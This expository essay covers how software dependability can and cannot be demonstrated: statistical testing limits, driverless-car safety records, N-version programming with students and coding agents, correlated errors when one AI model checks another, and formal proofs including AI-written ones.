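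Littlewood and Strigini began with an observer who knows nothing about the system. After it runs for *t* hours without failing, this observer should give it an even chance of running for another *t* hours without failing. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours therefore requires a billion hours of failure-free testing. A more confident prior shortens the test, but then most of the final confidence comes from the prior. To reach a median of a million hours to failure after only 1,000 hours of testing, the observer must believe before the test that the median is already roughly a million hours.

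A developer's good record could also support such a belief. If a method has succeeded on all of *n* earlier projects, and the assessor had no opinion of it beforehand, the probability that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes out of ten leave a 1 in 12 chance that the next system falls short. Even this assumes that the projects were alike and that someone had confirmed the reliability of all ten systems. Littlewood and Strigini also considered mathematical proofs and the use of several separately written versions of a program, which do not fail independently. They concluded that engineers could not validate ultra-high dependability in complex software before using it.

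Prior evidence can give more support to modest claims. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues consider an expert who states only one belief, for example that he is 99% sure a system fails on fewer than one demand in 100,000. In the worst case consistent with this belief, the system fails on one demand in 100,000 if he is right and on every demand if he is wrong. The chance of failure on the next demand is then just over 1%, nearly all of it from the 1% chance that he is wrong.

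Tests are good at removing doubt about whether a system fails often, because one that does will fail at least once in thousands of demands. After 4,600 failure-free demands, the same worst-case calculation gives about 1.1 failures in 100,000. If the expert had been only 90% sure, it would give about 1.9 in 100,000. The test alone would support a claim of only about one failure in 1,500 demands, at 95% confidence. But 4,600 demands are far too few to check the expert's figure of one in 100,000, so the result still depends on whether he has good grounds for believing it.

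The licensing of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England followed a less formal version of this reasoning. The station's owners wanted to claim that the software for shutting down the reactor would fail on at most one demand in 10,000. According to Bishop and colleagues, experts could not agree that the evidence was strong enough. A review of the whole plant found that one failure in 1,000 demands would be acceptable, partly because a simpler, hard-wired system stood behind the software. Regulators accepted the weaker claim based on the development process and a close analysis of the code. Representative tests after licensing supported that claim with high confidence.

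The lowest failure rate that anyone can demonstrate depends on the system, the evidence and the confidence that the decision needs, according to Littlewood and Strigini (2011) in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. People have often credited them with a fixed limit, usually one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, but they wrote, "In fact we did not say anything like this," and called a single limit for all systems absurd. They added that cheap computing had made much longer tests feasible since 1993, so doubts about the oracle and the test equipment now mattered more. Requirements had also risen. The protection system of a newly proposed British reactor was to fail on no more than one demand in a billion, 100 times stricter than the figure for Sizewell B's.

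### Whether software failures have probabilities

Some engineers reject the whole calculation because they think software has no failure rate. Metal parts wear out at measurable rates, but a program that fails on an input will fail on it every time, so these engineers consider software either right or wrong. The standards also differ. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, includes tables based on the rule of three, while DO-178C, the successor to the aircraft standard DO-178B, does not accept failure rates for software.

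Littlewood replies that the uncertainty is in the inputs. Although the program is deterministic, nobody knows when the next input that triggers a fault will arrive, so we still need probabilities to describe its failures.

Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, accept that a program either succeeds or fails on a given run, but deny that the probability of failure stays the same from run to run. They imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fail on 29 February 2020, by which time its users would have "a high degree of confidence" that it was correct.

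The rule of three does not support that confidence. If each hour counts as a case, the rule gives at most one bad hour in 11,680, but the program actually fails for one hour in every 1,461. The bound is wrong because hours of the same day share a date and so are not independent cases. If each day counts as a case, even this crude use of the rule gives a correct bound of at most about one bad day in 487, since the true rate is one in 1,461. Neither bound implies that the program is free of faults.

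Littlewood and Strigini (2022) replied in the same journal with *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, calling the failure to sample all the relevant dates "a textbook mistake". In another reply there, *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, Ladkin (2022) argued that Daniels and Tudor had never defined what counts as one trial. In Daniels and Tudor's other main example, a counter overflows after 65,535 runs, but this doesn't happen if engineers reset the memory before each trial.

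The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Daniels and Tudor allow that the method may suit a simple safety interlock that keeps nothing in memory, and Ladkin agrees with them that engineers cannot just look up a number in the IEC tables. Both sides also accept that testing cannot establish the low failure rates that airliners need.

Their real disagreement is over what should replace it. Daniels and Tudor rely on careful development and point to nearly 30 years in which no airliner was lost in passenger service because software written to DO-178B failed to implement its requirements. Littlewood and Strigini find the record impressive, but note that it is itself a statistical argument and became available only after the aircraft had flown. They have the better case on this point, because although a record of past systems can raise confidence in the next one, someone still has to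 estimate by how much.

Refusing to estimate a program's failure rate can also misdirect effort. Ashmore gives an example in which an accident happens if a program and its mechanical backup both fail, or if a third part fails by itself. The backup fails with probability 1 in 100 and the third part with probability 1 in 100,000. Engineers who treat the program as practically perfect will work on the third part. But if the program actually fails with probability 1 in 100, it and its backup fail together with probability 1 in 10,000, which is ten times the probability that the third part fails.

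### What driverless cars have shown so far

Driverless taxis have a large public record to compare with these limits. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, had covered more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reported 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death.

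By March 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 220.6 million miles and had about three crashes involving serious injury or death. Human drivers in the same areas had 0.23 such crashes per million miles, which would have meant about 50 over that distance. Allowing for chance, three crashes support a rate below about 0.035 per million miles at 95% confidence, less than a sixth of the human rate.

A city with no serious crashes may still provide little evidence of reliability. Waymo had none in three of its five cities, but the rule of three gives a different upper limit on the rate of serious crashes for each.

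| City | Driverless miles | Serious crashes expected at the human rate | Highest rate consistent with none (95%), per million miles | Human rate, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 51.8 million | 7.8 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 15.8 million | 2.7 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 5.4 million | 1.2 | 0.56 | 0.23 |

Only the Los Angeles figures show that the cars did better than human drivers. In Atlanta, a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 29% chance of a clean record.

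Deaths are much rarer than serious injuries, and Waymo does not yet publish a separate comparison for them because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. American roads as a whole have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. The limit of 0.035 serious crashes per million miles is 3.5 per 100 million, so it does not rule out a death rate above the human one. By the rule of three, the cars would need 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show that they were no worse than that average, or about 470 million if they had one. To show that they cut deaths by 80%, they would need 1.5 billion miles without a fatal crash.

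These sums use a national average that includes motorways and country roads. Waymo advises against national comparisons because crash rates vary so much from place to place, and its own comparison covers surface streets only. The operational profile matters here too. According to analysts cited by Quartz (2026), the cars keep to urban roads mapped in advance. None of the cities in the data gets much snow, so the record supports few claims about driving in a blizzard. The record also covers the cars together with the staff who advise them remotely in unusual situations.

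The oracle is fairly good for serious crashes, which US rules require Waymo to report. The figures for human drivers are less complete because drivers do not report every crash to the police. Waymo adjusts for this when it compares all injuries but not when it compares serious injuries, so the serious-injury comparison, if anything, makes human drivers look safer than they are.

Others have checked parts of the record. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*, a peer-reviewed study of 56 million miles found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) covers an analysis by the independent Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. The institute found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, although the cars did worse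 than human drivers in Austin.

Waymo's cars fall furthest short on the condition that the system stay unchanged. The company's totals combine every version of its software and hardware, and it relies on separate safety reviews before it releases a new one. Between March and June 2026 the fleet drove nearly four million miles a week. At that pace, Waymo could show in under a month that a single version causes serious crashes no more often than human drivers do, if that version had none in its first 13 million miles. Showing the same for deaths would take about a year and a half, and Waymo would probably have changed the software by then.

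## Why independent versions and checkers fail together

Testers cannot run one program long enough to show that it fails less than once in a billion hours. Engineers have therefore tried to build very reliable systems from several programs that are each only fairly reliable. Hardware designers were already running three computers side by side and using the answer that at least two of them gave. In 1978 Chen and Avižienis proposed a similar method for software and called it *N-version programming*. Separate teams write N programs from one specification without talking to each other. Every program runs on every input, and the system uses the majority's answer.

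### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose each of three versions fails on a case with probability *p*, and one version's failure doesn't change the others' chance of failing. Exactly two fail with probability 3*p*<sup>2</sup>(1 − *p*), and all three fail with probability *p*<sup>3</sup>. The majority therefore fails with probability 3*p*<sup>2</sup> − 2*p*<sup>3</sup>, which is very nearly 3*p*<sup>2</sup> when *p* is small. If each version fails once in 10,000 cases, the majority fails about once in 33 million. Testers would need only about 30,000 failure-free cases per version to support the one-in-10,000 rate, and could then calculate the majority's failure rate from the formula.

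But if all three versions fail on exactly the same cases, the majority fails as often as a single version. Testing cannot easily show whether versions fail independently or together. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the versions fail independently, a majority will fail at the same time about three times in 10 billion hours. If they instead fail together once in 10 million hours, testers could run the system for 100 years and probably never see it happen. Testers who assumed independence would then think the system over 300 times more reliable than it is.

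### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification for a simple anti-missile program that reads up to 100 radar points, checks 15 conditions, most of them geometric, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately. Each program had to pass 200 random acceptance tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

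Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with the 127 expected if they failed independently, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) on the software engineering blog Shape of Code. Eight programs failed at once on two cases. Many of the shared failures involved programs from different universities, so having the same teachers does not explain them.

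Engineers call the failure of several versions on the same case a *common-mode failure*. Four of the students made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not in a computer's limited precision. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them could be 180° as well as zero. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had already helped to debug. They later found that different faults in unrelated parts of two programs could also cause failures on the same input.

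Avižienis and some of his former students objected that the experiment had measured only a "casual programming process" with too little testing. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) that their programs had failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments for which the critics had published failure rates. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics had also rejected the assumption that versions fail independently, in a study of 20 programs written by a method close to the one the critics recommended.

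Voting helped a lot in Knight and Leveson's own data, and they never claimed it was useless. *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) reports that, in a million cases, the average single program failed 698 times and the average majority of three failed only 37 times. In the NASA group's data, the improvement ranged from about twofold to 64-fold, depending on which sensor failures the experimenters simulated. Littlewood and colleagues therefore doubted that three ordinary versions will always be better value than one very good one.

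### Inputs that are hard for everyone

A year before the experiment appeared, Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had explained why programmers who never meet can still fail together. They imagined the whole population of programmers who might have done the job. For each input *x*, they defined θ(*x*) as the share of those programmers whose program would fail on it. Two programs by randomly chosen programmers both fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*)<sup>2</sup>. Over all inputs, the average chance that both fail is

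mean of θ<sup>2</sup> = (mean of θ)<sup>2</sup> + variance of θ.

If the versions failed independently, the probability that they fail together would equal the first term alone. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

A few hard inputs can make joint failures much more common. Suppose no program fails on 999 of every 1,000 inputs, and 10% of programs fail on the remaining one. The average program then fails once in 10,000 cases, as before. Two programs fail together once in 100,000 cases, 1,000 times as often as independence predicts. A majority of three fails about once in 36,000 cases, compared with once in 33 million under independence. Voting still reduces failures, but only by a factor of three to four.

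In one of Eckhardt and Lee's illustrations, engineers who assumed that versions fail independently would expect five versions to bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but they would need 17. If more than half of programmers would get an input wrong, adding versions makes a wrong majority on that input more likely. A specification error like the one in Universal Credit can be the extreme case, because every team that follows the specification correctly gets the same inputs wrong.

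### The experiment repeated with coding agents

Writing several versions of a program used to multiply its cost, which largely confined the method to safety-critical systems. Coding agents, AI systems that write and test programs with little human help, have made extra versions cheap. In June 2026, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment with coding agents, using the original specification (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They combined five agent systems, 23 language models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, each meant to produce one program. Of the 69, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, 12 never delivered a program, five crashed and four gave wrong answers.

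On a million random cases, 27 of the 48 versions never failed, but two or more failed together on 429 cases. If the versions failed independently, the expected number would be 115.36. The excess is 29.20 standard deviations, far too large to be chance. Using different programming languages did not remove the excess, and many pairs of programs in different languages failed on exactly the same cases.

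Most of the failures came from two conditions that test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. A correct program finds the smallest circle that encloses the points. Many of the agents' programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be far larger when the points lie almost in a line, so they wrongly reported that the points did not fit. Fewer failures came from the specification's ambiguous description of angles. Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but their own analysis suggests that the main problem was hard geometry, since the wording about circles was clear enough.

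They then formed every possible group of three versions, 17,296 in all, and took the majority's answer in each.

| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | 27 | 48 |
| Versions with no failures | 6 | 27 |
| Cases where two or more versions failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | 127 | 115 |
| Mean failures per million, one version | 698 | 387 |
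| Mean failures per million, majority of three | 37 | 131 |
| The same, if failures were independent | at most 1.5 | at most 0.45 |

Majority voting in groups of three cut the agents' mean failures from 387.44 per million to 130.99, about a third of the original rate. If versions failed independently, the rate would be at most 3*p*<sup>2</sup>, or 0.45 per million, where *p* is the mean failure probability of a single version. The groups therefore failed about 290 times as often as independence predicts. About 68% of the groups (11,844) had no failures, compared with 56% of single versions. The worst group failed 419 times. Whenever two members of a group had made the same circle mistake, they outvoted the third.

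Ron and colleagues call this the strongest evidence yet that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. The gain is real, but much of it came from outvoting one bad program. That program failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the failures, while the other 47 averaged about 173 each. It had a 12% chance of passing the 200 acceptance tests. Another 285 random tests would have had a 95% chance of exposing it, and would probably have taken fewer resources than running three programs indefinitely. None of the 11 admitted programs from one agent system, OpenAI's Codex, failed, though nobody could have known this without a test oracle.

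The experiment used a single specification. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues ran a broader study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (July 2026), in which twelve language models wrote programs for 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. After discarding programs that failed three basic tests, they counted a program as reliable on a problem only if it passed every remaining test. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for a majority of three and 0.91 for a majority of five. These gains were 43% and 44% of what they would have been if the programs had failed independently. When one model wrote all the programs, the shares fell to 27% for three and 24% for five. Changing the prompt made little difference, and failures overlapped even more on boundary cases, such as the largest allowed input.

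No combination beat the best single model. The best pairing scored 0.97, but one of its two models scored 0.98 alone. The study did not test the largest models, and it left out problems that nearly every program solved or failed. Contest problems are also short and precisely worded, and Nogueira and colleagues expect less independence in ordinary software, where requirements are vaguer.

### When one AI system checks another

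Many organisations now use one AI model to check another's work, because human checkers are slow and expensive. The third premise of the case for delegation is that people may rely on judgement they cannot specify if they can check its results. A second model provides such a check only if it catches the first one's errors. When the two agree, they may both be right or may have made the same mistake.

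Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the term *false agreement* for cases where both models accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate of false agreement is

*p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + ρ√(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)*p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)).

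If one model accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%, both will accept 0.5% of them if their errors are independent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.25, about what Gorbett and colleagues measured between models' written answers, both will accept 2.1%. This share can't exceed 5%, because the two models can't both be wrong more often than the better one is. In tests of 15 models, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false.

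Choosing a checker from a different developer helps only a little. When Gorbett and colleagues read models' verdicts from their internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. False agreement on false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly when they read the activity another way. Each model's accuracy mattered more than its family.

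Some shared errors can be detected without an answer key. In an example from Gorbett and colleagues, a model that accepts both "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72" must be wrong about one of them. But if two models both accept only the false statement, their answers are consistent, and this check misses the error.

Adding checkers soon stops helping. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For each of the 1,000 items, the answer that most of 100 people had chosen counted as right. A panel of *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ is worth about *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)φ) independent votes. The measured correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than about 2.6.

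All nine judges were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 72.0% for the panel's majority over all items. Unanimity was therefore good evidence, but far weaker than if the errors had been independent, when unanimous answers would have been right 99.99% of the time. The panel did hardly any better than its best member, which scored 71.8%, and on two other sets of questions the best member clearly beat the panel. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable minority readings.

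The same pattern appears where the answers are less open to dispute. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. For forecasts, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between three leading models' errors. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters from earlier research.

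The evidence is mixed on whether better models will share fewer errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the mistakes of more accurate models overlap more, but Nogueira and colleagues found that programs written by stronger models failed in more distinctive ways. More accurate models also make fewer mistakes in total, so they agree on wrong answers less often even if the correlation between their errors stays the same.

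Disagreement is more useful than agreement because, when only one answer can be right, it proves that at least one is wrong. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310's control system for its wing flaps and slats, which ran two programs and disconnected itself if their outputs differed by too much. The crew could still land safely using backup procedures. A Swedish railway system turned its signals red when its two programs disagreed. An office could likewise send a case to an official when two models disagree, but this would not catch errors the models share.

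An organisation can measure how often a model and its checker share errors. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) proposes comparing how often the checker misses the first model's errors with how often it misses errors planted from another source. If it misses 30% of the first kind and 10% of the second, the first model's errors get past the checker three times as often as they would if the two failed independently. Buying the two models from different companies does not replace this measurement, because both may have learned from much the same public data.

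Ghanem also argues that a different kind of checker, such as a tool that analyses code by fixed rules or one that checks mathematical proofs, can restore independence for the faults it covers. A human reviewer can also help, but is no longer independent after reading the machine's verdict. Ghanem has not measured how much any of these would help. A proof checker does not tend to make the same errors as a language model, but it can only compare a program with its written specification.

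## What meeting a specification proves

Tests cover only the cases that testers run, whereas a mathematical proof can cover every possible input and so avoid the long waits of reliability testing. A successful proof may seem to establish the first premise of the case for delegation, that the system meets its specification. The second premise, that the specification captures intent, is harder to establish, and computer scientists and philosophers have disagreed about how much a proof helps.

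### A proof about five lines of code

The factorial of a whole number *n*, written *n*!, is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to *n*, and 0! is 1 by definition. This program computes it:

```
f := 1
k := 0
while k < n:
    k := k + 1
    f := f × k
```

The specification requires the program to stop with f equal to *n*! for any whole number *n* from zero up. In the classic method, the verifier attaches mathematical statements called *assertions* to points in the program and shows that each follows from the ones before. *Program Verification* illustrates this with a different factorial program. For the program here, one assertion at the top of the loop is enough: f = k! and k ≤ *n*.

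1. It holds at the start, when f is 1 and k is 0.
2. If it holds before a pass through the loop, it holds afterwards, because the pass multiplies k! by k + 1, which gives (k + 1)!.
3. Each pass raises k by one, so k eventually reaches *n* and the loop stops. At that point f = *n*!.

A proof that a program computes the factorial *n*! correctly for every whole number *n* covers infinitely many values, which no amount of testing could. But if the computer stores whole numbers in 32 bits, as many programs do, the program gives 13! as 1,932,053,504 instead of 6,227,020,800. The proof is correct, but it is about mathematical whole numbers, which have no upper limit. The machine's whole numbers stop at 2,147,483,647 and then wrap round to negative values.

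### Smith's argument

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar's signals. The people who met to assess the threat did not believe the report because the system was new, international tension was fairly low and the Soviet leader was in New York. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985), presented to a congress of physicians against nuclear war, tells this story and asks whether proving the system correct would have prevented the alarm. Smith thought it would not have, for a reason that applies to every program.

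Designers begin with a domain model, which has to leave things out. A model for calculating drug doses includes the patient's weight but not their taste in music. Traffic lights that detect vehicles by their metal often miss bicycles, which contain too little of it. The designers then write two descriptions in the model's terms. The specification describes what should happen, such as one milk delivery to each shop by the shortest route, and the program describes how to do it, turn by turn.

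A proof of correctness shows that anything that follows the program will satisfy the specification. It compares two formal descriptions written in the same terms and does not check whether those terms fit the world. But a computer that lands aircraft or gives drugs acts in the world, so it can do harm even if the proof is perfect. If the domain model at Thule left out the moon, a program could have fully met a specification based on that model and still produced the alarm. Smith wanted computer scientists to call what such a proof shows "relative consistency". He considered the word "correctness" to be "somewhere between misleading and immoral".

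A specification can also fail to express what its writers want even when the domain model is adequate. In Smith's example, a program has to factor a number C, and the specification requires it to find numbers A and B such that A × B = C. The programmer proves that the program meets the specification, enters 14 and expects 2 and 7. The program returns 1 and 14, which satisfies the specification. Ruling out 1 still allows −1 and −14. Requiring both numbers to be greater than 1 excludes that answer too, but then no program can meet the specification for a prime number such as 13.

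Smith also imagined ordering a refrigerator under a contract precise enough to guarantee satisfaction. The buyer might specify a temperature between 3 and 6°C, a power limit of 200 watts and a volume of half a cubic metre. A cold plastic bag might meet those terms, as might a machine that weighs more than a ton or one that flings out projectiles when someone opens the door. A good refrigerator would fail to meet them if it warmed up because its owner had put a working toaster inside. People who write contracts rely on common sense to cover such cases, and Smith noted that computer programs had none.

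He thinks simulation does not close the gap because its builders also work from a domain model, so it tests only whether the program behaves well in the model's terms. This is true of a simulation built entirely from its makers' assumptions. But engineers can also test a program on recordings of real signals, which may contain things nobody thought to put in the model. For example, a month of radar recordings from Greenland would have included echoes from the moon.

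Smith saw some value in proofs. Trying to construct one forces people to make their domain model explicit, which often exposes mistakes. He also expected models to fit orderly domains, such as warehouse stock or the flight paths of landing aircraft, better than negotiations or other domains that depend on people's intentions. Universal Credit's domain model did not fit Danielle Johnson's pay, even though the benefit's calculations look orderly.

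### The dispute over program proofs

Six years before Smith's paper, De Millo and colleagues had argued that nobody could gain confidence in program proofs. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem, they wrote, because other mathematicians read its proof, restate it and use it in their own work. Even then, mistakes can last, as when Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for eleven years before someone found the flaw. Proofs about programs are long and shallow, and nobody would read them for pleasure or to borrow an idea. De Millo and colleagues pictured a programmer who feeds 300 lines of code to an automatic verifier and returns to find a 20,000-line verification. They predicted that, for real programs, the verifier's message "will never read 'VERIFIED'".

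They also made two points that have lasted better. First, people's requirements are informal and a program is formal, so the step from one to the other has to be informal. Second, a proof that a program agrees with its formal specification is worth something only if the two have independent origins. In practice, programmers change each after looking at the other.

The philosopher James Fetzer objected on other grounds in *Program verification* (1988). He argued that people can prove things about algorithms because algorithms are logical structures, but a program running on a machine is part of a physical process, and knowledge of physical processes is always uncertain. He wrote that program verification was "not even a theoretical possibility" as a completely reliable guarantee of performance.

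Fetzer was attacking a position associated with Tony Hoare, one of the founders of the field, who had called programming "an exact science" in which deduction from a program's text could, in principle, reveal everything it would do. But Hoare had allowed for the machine. According to a passage in Rapaport's *Can Programs Be Verified?* (2012), he thought that proofs about the program, the compiler and the hardware would leave confidence "limited only by the reliability of the electronics". (A compiler translates a program into the machine's own instructions.)

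Fetzer's article drew many angry letters. In 1989 the logician Jon Barwise tried to calm the dispute with *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, which treated program verification as ordinary applied mathematics. An engineer proves a theorem about a model and relies on the theorem as far as the model fits the real thing. Models of computers fit unusually well because people designed the machines and understand them. Barwise thought both sides tended to confuse a model with the thing it represents, which he called the "Fallacy of Identification".

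Barwise saw a much larger gap between proving that a program carries out an algorithm and showing that a whole system is correct. The algorithm may be wrong for the job, and people would also need a reliable model of the system's surroundings and its users, including what the users believe and want. He wrote that modelling the computer or the solar system was "a piece of cake" by comparison. Barwise cited Smith here, and the two largely agree. Smith shows that no proof can guarantee that a model of the domain fits the world, and Barwise adds that experience can still give good reason to believe that it does.

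In *Program and Code* (2022), Hähnle distinguishes the program, a mathematical object, from the code, which runs on a machine. He says Fetzer showed that nobody can verify code, then wrongly concluded that nobody can verify programs. Hähnle thinks the gap matters little in practice because the tools that turn programs into code rarely introduce errors. But he accepts that "correct" means nothing until someone has specified an application context. For example, most verification tools let users treat a computer's integers as if they had no size limit, which is harmless for small numbers but gives wrong results for numbers as large as 13 factorial.

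Ladkin's *Fetzer* (2019), a post to a mailing list on system safety, gives the shortest reply to the claim that verification is impossible. If a specification is logically equivalent to "true", it excludes nothing, and a one-step proof shows that any real program meets it. This refutes the claim, but it also means that readers learn nothing from the word "verified" until they have read the specification.

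### Verified software in practice

Engineers have since verified several large programs, and other people have searched them for bugs. CompCert, a C compiler, was among the first major successes, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). Researchers later tested it with Csmith, which generates random C programs, and found bugs in its unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation stages.

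That result comes from *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), a blog post whose author ran a similar search for bugs in lean-zip. Ten AI agents had written this compression program and proved it correct in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs. One of the main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns the original. The author removed the theorems so they wouldn't discourage the AI agent doing the search, then had the agent test the program with malformed inputs. After 105,823,818 runs, the agent had found no memory errors in the verified code.

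It did find two faults in the surrounding code. One was in the part that unpacks archives, which nobody had proved anything about. A 156-byte file could crash that part by listing the size of its contents as several exabytes. The other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + *n*. For the largest possible *n*, the sum wrapped round, as 13! does, to 23, and the program could then write far past the end of the reserved space.

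The round-trip theorem has a gap similar to the one with 1 and 14. A "compressor" and decompressor that both leave every file unchanged would satisfy it. The project guards against this with proofs about the compression method itself, and the program passed the original software's test suite, according to slides from the Lean team (2026).

Operating-system kernels, the core programs that control a computer's memory and devices, are harder to verify. Engineers spent about ten times as long on the proof for the seL4 kernel as on its design and programming, according to ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026). In 2026, Kaashoek and Zeldovich at MIT verified xv6, a small Unix-like kernel, in 102 days with AI agents writing the proofs. Their paper, *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), reports 1.6 million lines of proof for 6,657 lines of code, or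 about 240 to one. They also found 11 bugs in xv6, some of which would have crashed it.

They also found a bug in the official model of the processor, which their proof had to assume was correct. This supports Smith's remark that attempting a proof can expose mistakes in a model. Here, though, people could compare the model with a design that others had written, and no such document exists for the night sky over Greenland.

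Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved that if a user types `echo hello world`, the system can print only "hello world" or one of a list of errors. A system that never printed anything would also satisfy the theorem, so they ran xv6 and watched it print. Their proof also does not rule out one program reading another's secrets.

### Proofs written by AI systems

Verified software was rare because people had to write the proofs by hand. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) dates the change to the leading AI models of late 2025. Proofs are much easier to check than to find, so a language model can keep producing candidates, many of them wrong, until an ordinary program accepts one. ImperialViolet's author found that several models could prove strong properties of a decompression routine in about 20 minutes.

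*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents at Google DeepMind proved key security properties of the software behind the Signal messaging service, writing about 6.5 million lines of proof about the unmodified machine code. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved properties of 123 open-source libraries. These proofs run to about 180 million lines, and the work exposed hundreds of bugs that earlier automated testing had missed, according to OpenNET's report on the project (2026).

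De Millo and colleagues were wrong to say that a verifier's message would never read "VERIFIED". A small program checks these proofs, so nobody has to read them. People can examine the checker instead, and Lean now has several separately written ones.

People still have to use a proof checker properly. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that let Lean accept an absurd proof of the theorem. Lean's logic and its compiled code gave different results for the same operation on text, and anything can be proved from that contradiction. The false proof worked only because it used an option that relies on the compiler as well as the checker, and Lean lists that extra assumption on request. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) likewise advises readers to test AI-written Lean code before relying on it.

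In *Vero* (2026), the best agent proved about 87% of the individual specifications it received but finished far fewer complete software projects. A more lasting limit than the agents' ability is that somebody has to supply the specification. To rely on DeepMind's proofs, people must trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model. Anthropic avoided most of this work by turning existing crash tests into specifications. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that these proofs cover 239 entry points and inputs under 64 megabytes in a modelled environment. Within those bounds, they rule out crashes, memory errors and failures of the programs' built-in checks, but a benefits program with such a proof could still get every award wrong.

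### From intent to specification

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) calls the difference between what people mean and what a program does the *intent gap*. Suppose someone asks for a program to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The program could return 1, 2, 3, 4, keeping one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, keeping only the numbers that appeared once. A coding agent will pick one, and its code will look right either way. Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, wants AI systems to turn such requests into specifications that a machine can check, but "there is no oracle for specification correctness other than the user".

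He proposes measuring specifications against examples of correct behaviour. A specification is *sound* on those examples if it accepts every right answer, and *complete* to the extent that it rejects altered versions of those answers.

The language model GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists share. It required every element of the result to be in both lists, with no repeats, and expert reviewers had labelled it "strong". For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, it accepts the right answer, 2, 3, but it also accepts an empty list, which contains no element that breaks the rule. Automated checks caught this, and the repair was to require an element to be in the result *if and only if* it is in both lists. Across the full set of specifications, the checks found three wrongly labelled specifications and two inconsistent ones that human labellers had missed.

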